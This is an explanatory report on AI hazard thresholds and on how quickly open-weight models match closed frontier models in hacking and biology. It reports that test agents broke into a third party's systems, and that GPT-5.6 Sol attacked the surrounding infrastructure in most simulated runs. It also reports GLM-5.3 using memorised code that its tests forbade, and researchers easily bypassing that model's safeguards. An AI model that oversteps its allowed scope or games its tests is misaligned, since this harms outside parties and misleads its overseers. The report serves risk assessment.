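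Irregular, an outside testing company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. Laboratory targets also have no security staff to notice an intrusion and respond, so a successful test doesn't show whether an attack would succeed outside the lab.

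In AI research, Astra resolved 78% of 41 bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which is below OpenAI's threshold for High. Anthropic kept its estimate of the danger from automated research at "low" in its August 2026 risk report, but was less confident because its best task-based tests no longer challenge the models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

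### Trials with human novices

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other available tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Active Site, is the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 people also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

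The main outcome was success at three core tasks: keeping human cells healthy as they multiplied, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The model group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The models in the trial most likely gave these novices modest help, but too few participants finished for the trial to detect it reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated uplift on a typical task was about 1.4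 times, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

The models beat virologists in an exam but gave novices little help in the lab, perhaps because laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models had also given a lot of bad advice. It reexamined the chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right fragments from a bank of 17.

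Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the model group had used both the right DNA fragments and the right method on their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as asking for the right fragments, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people assembled the DNA, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower rate had made the bench work look like the main obstacle. The 29 may have been the abler participants, so others might not have done as well with better advice. But a good part of the failure happened at a step that needs no manual skill, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues think a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

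The uplift is already large on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the British institute found non-experts with a model almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The institute also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Together with the Active Site trial, these results suggest that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's success by four or five on computer-based tasks and by perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory.

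METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a randomised comparison of newer models in AI research. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its later model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain, but the study was a pilot with a single task, and most research involves much more than making a script faster.

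Uplift trials take too long for a company to rely on them when deciding whether to release its next model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that they can take months to plan and run. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. A developer who waits that long to publish weights will understand the risk much better, but competitors may have released several models in the meantime.

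### From the laboratory to actual harm

Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. A real attack would require all of that, as well as someone who wanted to carry it out. Laboratory uplift therefore isn't a direct measure of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an informed guess, with no record of past AI-assisted outbreaks to check it against.

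WDBO reports that, between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found users seeking help with research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases are evidence of intent, but they can't show how far those users would have got with or without a model's help.

AI cyberattacks have already reached this last step by accident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. In later simulations of the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

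### The first declarations

Developers began to declare dangerous capability levels before they had proof that their models had reached them. The table lists the first such declarations for closed models and later ones that strengthened them.

| Date | Developer and model | Area | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology and chemistry | Stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out the danger |
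| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical level not ruled out |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic, its current models | Biology and chemistry | Acts as though they have crossed the lower weapons threshold |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | Meets the Critical level |

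ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of filters against weapons-related requests and protections against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic activated it for Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, according to gentic.news. Anthropic's language has since become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had "likely" crossed the lower threshold. Webull reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was acting as though its models could significantly help people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

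OpenAI's biological rating is still a precaution, even for Astra, but its cybersecurity rating came to rest on demonstrated capability within a year. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Three and a half weeks later it had evidence of working attacks. However, the detailed public evidence from its own experts covers only one browser and one operating system, so the claim about "many" hardened systems still depends partly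 on judgement.

Any measurement of the crossing lag depends on whether it starts from a precaution or a demonstration. For biology, open-weight developers have had a year and a half to catch up if the lag is measured from the precaution of May 2025. No model has yet been shown to enable a novice to make a biological weapon, so a lag measured from that demonstration has not begun.

Precaution is usually the better rule for closed models because a company can loosen filters that prove too strict, though until then they hinder legitimate researchers. Anyone who acts only on proof will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold, because proof takes so long to produce. gentic.news calls this a structural bias and suggests intermediate warning levels to offset it. The argument for precaution is even stronger for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

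Declaring a precaution doesn't guarantee that it works. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in filtering, lasting until April 2026, that Anthropic had failed to notice.

### Why a released model can become more dangerous

A test measures what a model can do with particular tools, prompts and time to think, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A model that was below the hazard level at release can later reach that level without any change to its weights, as people find better ways to use it.

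The simplest way is to give the model better tools. The model in *ABC-Bench* often failed to check its own work in simulation. It did better with the real robot, probably because the researchers kept running its scripts and returning the error messages until no errors remained. In its browser test, OpenAI gave Astra web access, debugging software and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. Testing Astra through a plain chat window would have made it look like a much weaker attacker.

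Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on chosen material that starts from a model's published weights and changes them. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It can teach a model a specialism or remove its refusals. OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual refusals, to test for Critical biological abilities.

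Users can also use more computation on each answer by letting the model reason for longer or try repeatedly. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Similarly, in Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

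Repeated attempts help most when failure wastes little time or money and success is obvious. A hacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, but a novice with 20 virus protocols would need laboratory tests, each of which could take weeks, to learn whether any of them worked. Extra computation also stops helping at some point. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more computation per answer unless researchers first found better ways to apply it.

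A developer can retest a closed model when a new tool appears, and add safeguards or withdraw it. With open weights, the developer can allow for later improvements in the model's capabilities only before release. A careful tester would fine-tune the model, remove its refusals, give it the best tools and plenty of computation, and leave a margin below the hazard level.

### Training compute as a stand-in

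Testing a model this thoroughly is slow and expensive, so many laws use training compute to select models for scrutiny. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend compute as an "initial filter" because more compute generally means more capability, and compute is easier to quantify than the other ingredients of a model. A compute threshold identifies models that might be dangerous, and capability tests then show which of them are. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes compute thresholds as simple and clean, though imprecise.

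Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better methods contribute to the problem, as does extra computation per answer, which makes a model more capable without adding to the training total. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, to get comparable abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning adds so little compute that a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could receive another 1% and still be just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

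Counting the computation spent on answers would not easily fix the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that the total would then depend on how people use the model as well as on how its developer made it. For an open-weight model, nobody can know the total in advance.

Hooker's objection is strongest against a rule that treats a compute threshold as the hazard level. Such a rule would restrict large harmless models and permit small dangerous ones. A threshold that only decides which models must be tested does less damage when it catches a harmless model, because testing can clear it. But it still misses dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody is required to test them. For nonproliferation, missing a dangerous model is the more serious mistake, especially if the developer publishes the weights. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models,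 but it would also require many more tests.

A separate, lower threshold for models specialized in risky fields would avoid some of that extra testing. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The general threshold was a thousand times higher.

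## How long do open-weight models take to reach levels judged dangerous?

The crossing lag for a hazard level ends when someone publishes the weights of a model that reaches that level. Researchers more often measure a general lag, by combining an open-weight model's scores on many tests and finding the oldest closed model that did equally well.

The two lags can differ because a model may be better or worse at a dangerous skill than at other tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was relatively good at hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared it with closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old by then. Its hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four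 months old.

When the frontier jumps suddenly, the lag in months can also overstate how much less capable open models are. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 on a hacking test in February, and a new one scores 80 in April. An open model that scores 78 in August is six months behind by the usual method, because the last closed model it matched came out in February. But it is almost as good as the April model, and an attacker might not notice the difference.

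According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the closed frontier on general benchmarks by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up slightly from around three months in October 2025. The gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 in Tech Jacks Solutions' summary. Other estimates vary a lot, even for the same model. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model from April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts it only 2.2 months behind. The estimated lag therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests.

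The table gives crossing lags for particular levels, as of 5 December 2026. "More than" means no open model has publicly reached the level, so the lag is still growing.

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model with comparable evidence | Lag | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: meaningful help for novices | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (as a precaution) | None shown publicly | More than 18 months on direct evidence, but probably shorter in reality | Weak, because tests of open models say little about dangerous skills |
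| Biology: specialised DNA models | None came first | Evo 2, February 2025 | None | No agreed hazard level |
| Cyberattack: OpenAI's High level | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months | Good for short tasks, weaker for long attacks |
| Cyberattack: building complete exploits alone | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Almost 5 months | Fairly good for exploits, disputed for hacking as a whole |
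| Cyberattack: OpenAI's Critical level | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None shown publicly | More than 3 months | Good for Astra, but few comparable tests of open models |
| Autonomous work: completing a multistage attack | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 7 months | Good, but in simulated networks and not an official hazard level |
| Autonomous work: automated AI research | None declared | None | Not yet started | Developers judge their own models |

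### Cyberattack

The cleanest measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It compares open models with closed ones, including GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 required a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 required a professional with at least ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, which are both four months older.

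Short tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which is what OpenAI's definition of High is mostly about. AISI therefore also uses simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, almost seven months before GLM-5.2. By this measure, GLM-5.2 had not caught up with the February models, and the lag for the High level was longer than four months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because a step is too hard or because the model loses track of what it is doing in a long job.

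A month later, on 16 July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and promised the weights by 27 July. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

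Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws on which Astra later scored 100%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

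Anthropic has no formal hazard level for cyberattack, but it clearly judged Claude Mythos Preview dangerous. The model was announced on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders at first because, according to Anthropic, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Epoch AI also found that it was a big jump over earlier models.

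Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open model with strengths similar to Mythos Preview's, on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Mythos Preview sets the hazard level and GLM-5.3 reaches it, an open-weight model took four months and three weeks to reach that level.

The evidence that GLM-5.3 reaches that level comes largely from Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in presenting an open competitor as dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both models have strong abilities to build complete exploits autonomously. Anthropic's researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

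Other results mostly support Anthropic's conclusion about exploits. According to KrASIA, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The test setups differed, but they gave similar results for GLM-5.2 (24.4% from Z.ai and 21.4% from CAISI). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

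GLM-5.3 is probably weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking overall. Z.ai says the model is better at finding and confirming flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking skills, which combines several tests. That would put it level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

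The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later open model, scored 81% on a hacking test even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data. Its predecessor scored 33%, close to Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench, so the test may have been ExploitBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November. If the test was ExploitBench, an open model had passed Mythos Preview's score within seven months, regardless of how one judges GLM-5.3.

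OpenAI's Critical level, which involves flaws unknown to the software's makers, is higher still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the closest open-weight result, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim needed to click only once. The model worked from the corrected code that Firefox's makers publish before an update reaches users. This is a serious ability, but the corrected code reveals where the flaw is, which makes the job much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

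No open model has publicly met the Critical definition in the three months since OpenAI declared that Astra did. That is only weak evidence of what open models can do, because few testers are likely to repeat the long supervised attacks that OpenAI's experts ran with Astra.

It is hard to tell whether the cyber lag is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. Epoch's October 2026 figure is near the top of the newer range. AISI cautioned in July that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 repeated much of that jump within weeks of the warning, at least for exploits.

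### Autonomous work

Automated AI research has no crossing lag yet. OpenAI tested Astra and rated it below the company's High level, and Anthropic has not declared that its models have crossed its threshold. Even if a regulator counted METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic as the crossing, the lag would have started only weeks ago.

Hacking tests can serve as a substitute because they measure whether a model can keep working towards a goal through many dependent steps. In CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks from the testing company Irregular, a model must choose a route, coordinate its actions and recover when an approach fails. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model still scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve scenarios a few months later, starting with GPT-5.2, which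 OpenAI had released in December. Kimi K3 reached the same point in July 2026, about seven months after GPT-5.2's release.

A single success is a low bar, and open models are still well short of succeeding reliably. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open model. In those three, it moved between several machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. Astra had solved nine of ten long scenarios in Irregular's tests.

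The lag may be longer for engineering work, which is closer to AI research. PortBench, a private CAISI test, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although the two were similar at hacking. So in June 2026, GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind in this kind of work.

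### Biology

For biology, the count starts in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. An open model therefore reaches the level by matching a model that was only suspected of being dangerous. It is hard to establish whether one has, because testers tend to publish much less about dangerous biological skills than about hacking.

OpenAI ran the most direct test of an open model in August 2025, before it published the weights of its own model, gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe training versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, in order to estimate what a skilled attacker might achieve with the published weights. In both areas the altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that the company had rated below High. They were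 at most slightly better at biology than open models already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study is a good example of how to test open-weight models, since it measured both the version OpenAI would publish and the version an attacker would build. But its results were reassuring only while no stronger open model existed. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have almost certainly passed o3's level in hacking, since they are comparable to closed models released at least seven months after o3. They have probably passed it in biology too, but the evidence for that is indirect.

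CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how little the public tests reveal. CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often and in more detail than the US models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong advice would look as dangerous as one that gave good advice.

General science tests suggest that GLM-5.2 has extensive scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91.4%, compared with 92.9% for Mythos Preview. The gap was wider on FrontierScience, which tests reasoning with olympiad problems. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Neither test covers the laboratory troubleshooting that OpenAI treats as a bottleneck for novices.

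Based on these results, an open model probably first matched Opus 4 between August 2025 and June 2026, a crossing lag of roughly three to 13 months. In August 2025, even a deliberately strengthened gpt-oss fell short of o3. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model seven months newer than Opus 4. This estimate assumes that biological skill roughly follows general ability, which could be wrong if a developer removed biology from the training data.

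Open-weight models might take longer to match frontier models at practical laboratory help than at written knowledge, because practical help can depend on judging what a photograph shows. Open models trail by about seven months on an Epoch test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Furniture assembly is a poor proxy for cell culture, but the result is still a reason not to apply the general four-month lag to laboratory guidance.

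### Specialised biological models

Measuring a crossing lag makes sense only if a closed model reaches the dangerous level first. That is often not the case for models trained on biological data, because academic and nonprofit groups build many of them and publish the weights immediately.

Evo 2 is the best-known example. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, published it with collaborators in February 2025. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from many kinds of organisms, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. No closed version preceded it, so defenders had no advance warning and got access on the same day as potential attackers. An adaptation buffer for such a model has to come from other measures, such as tests before publication or controls on who can order synthetic DNA.

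The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion pieces of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each piece of data, which puts its training at 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 22 times the 10²³ threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump had revoked a month before Evo 2's release. The order would have required the developers to report the model to the government but would not have stopped them from publishing it.

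There is no agreed way to judge whether Evo 2 is dangerous. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. In September 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. This took experts and a well-equipped laboratory. A hazard level for specialised models would therefore have to measure how much they help experts, while the lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly concern help for people with basic training.

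Some specialised models do follow the usual order, with a closed model first and a comparable open one later. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to, in May 2024 without releasing its weights. Researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy, six months later.

### Which way the errors run

Published scores could make open models look better than they are. Developers know the public benchmarks and can train on similar problems, and the answers often end up in the training data. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training. Sometimes the memorized code gave an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed a flaw the model had already found. The model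 kept using such code in separate tests that forbade it. Irregular has also seen closed models do this, so it inflates scores for both groups and shortens the measured lag only if open models benefit more.

CAISI's coding tests give some evidence that they do. SWE-Bench Verified is public and takes its problems from well-known software projects, while PortBench is private. To compare gaps on tests of different difficulty, one can convert each score to odds by dividing it by the share of failures. The table shows how many times higher each closed model's odds were than GLM-5.2's.

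| Closed model | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

GLM-5.2 is much further behind two of the three closed models on the private test, as one would expect if it had been tuned to public benchmarks. But the third comparison shows no difference, and rewriting programs is a different skill from fixing bugs. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test, so a lag calculated from Z.ai's claims would be too short.

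Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, with suitable prompts, tools and computation. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards but did not remove the refusals built into every model. An attacker with open weights could remove those refusals and keep improving the tools around the model for years.

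GLM-5.3 shows that further training can make a published model much more capable. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got the higher ExploitBench score through more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Someone with enough chips and skill might have achieved something similar starting from the June weights. For such a group, the exploit-building level was within reach about two months earlier than the release of GLM-5.3 suggests. Few criminals could run training on that scale, but a government probably could.

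The start date is uncertain too, because developers have a closed model for some time before they announce it. Mythos Preview must have existed before 7 April, and OpenAI was already unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra in early August, before the model's release. Every lag in cyberattack is therefore longer if measured from the day the ability first existed. Tech Jacks Solutions makes the same point about Epoch's general lag of four months. The time before the announcement matters if somebody steals the weights during it. But it does little to help outside defenders prepare, since they don't yet know the model exists, so the public announcement is the better starting point for measuring the adaptation buffer.

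Developers of open-weight models also wait before publishing the weights, though usually not for long. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model, and Z.ai took two weeks with GLM-5.3. Dating an open model by its announcement would therefore make its crossing lag slightly too short.

### From published weights to a home computer

Published weights are of little use without hardware that can run them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card. CAISI ran the previous version on specialised data-centre chips.

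Models small enough for consumer hardware catch up later. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the closed frontier within a year. If hacking skill follows that pattern, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview will run on a home computer by about April 2027, roughly seven months after GLM-5.3's weights became public. This projection is rough because Epoch measured general performance, and a small model may match frontier models on benchmarks but fall behind them in long attacks.

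This further delay offers limited protection because anyone can rent suitable chips by the hour. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Companies that rent out computers have customer records and can close accounts, but these controls no longer apply once a model runs at home.

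### A range for each area

For cyberattack, a crossing lag of four to seven months fits the evidence on the levels that closed models reached between February and April 2026. The lower figure comes from short tasks, and the upper one from Epoch's index and the simulated networks. Benchmark tuning and weak elicitation bias the estimate in opposite directions, and neither seems large enough to move the range by more than a couple of months. At the Critical level, the lag has already lasted more than three months, and it would fall within the same range if an open model matched that level between January and April 2027.

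In the only measured case for autonomous work, which involved simulated attacks, open-weight models took about seven months to cross the threshold. For AI research, no range of times can be estimated until a developer or a regulator declares that a closed model has crossed the threshold.

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models take three to 13 months to match the written knowledge of biology that worried Anthropic in May 2025. Nobody has measured how long they take to match closed models' hands-on help, since even closed models have not been shown to give novices enough of it. For specialised models such as Evo 2, the lag can be zero.

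## Why does a given capability get cheaper, and what does that do to each kind of line?

Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities all at once. Abilities also spread without any release, though more slowly, because building a model as good as last year's takes less money and computation each year. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to label photographs in the ImageNet test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This trend lets newcomers cross a fixed threshold without downloading or stealing an existing model. It also makes any threshold measured in training compute go out of date.

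### What makes a capability cheaper

Chips improve the most steadily. The computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Cheaper chips let more developers afford a large training run, but they don't change how many operations it takes to train a given model.

Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a 2020 model, but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from such comparisons that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. It attributes much of the recent progress to data. Developers once trained on raw web pages but now filter them heavily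 and add text written by other models.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation therefore makes an existing capability much cheaper to copy, but somebody has to train the stronger model first, and the 3% doesn't include that compute.

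A developer can also use less compute for training and more for each answer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a simple version of this trade-off, in which halving training compute and doubling the compute per answer leaves performance unchanged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a different rate, at which a tenfold reduction in compute per answer requires 10 to 100 times more training compute. If that trade-off also works in reverse, a model trained just below a 10²⁵ threshold could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ or more by using ten times the usual compute per answer.

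The trade has limits. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports sharply diminishing returns from extra computation on long tasks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that dangerous amounts of extra computation may need large clusters that a regulator could already be monitoring. But paying more per answer suits an attacker with one target better than a company with millions of customers, because the extra cost recurs with every task.

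### The distillation allegations of 2026

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

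The requests mainly concerned reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric, which gives a developer material for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, in an advisory on distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* dates the alleged activity back to late 2024. The agencies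 called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

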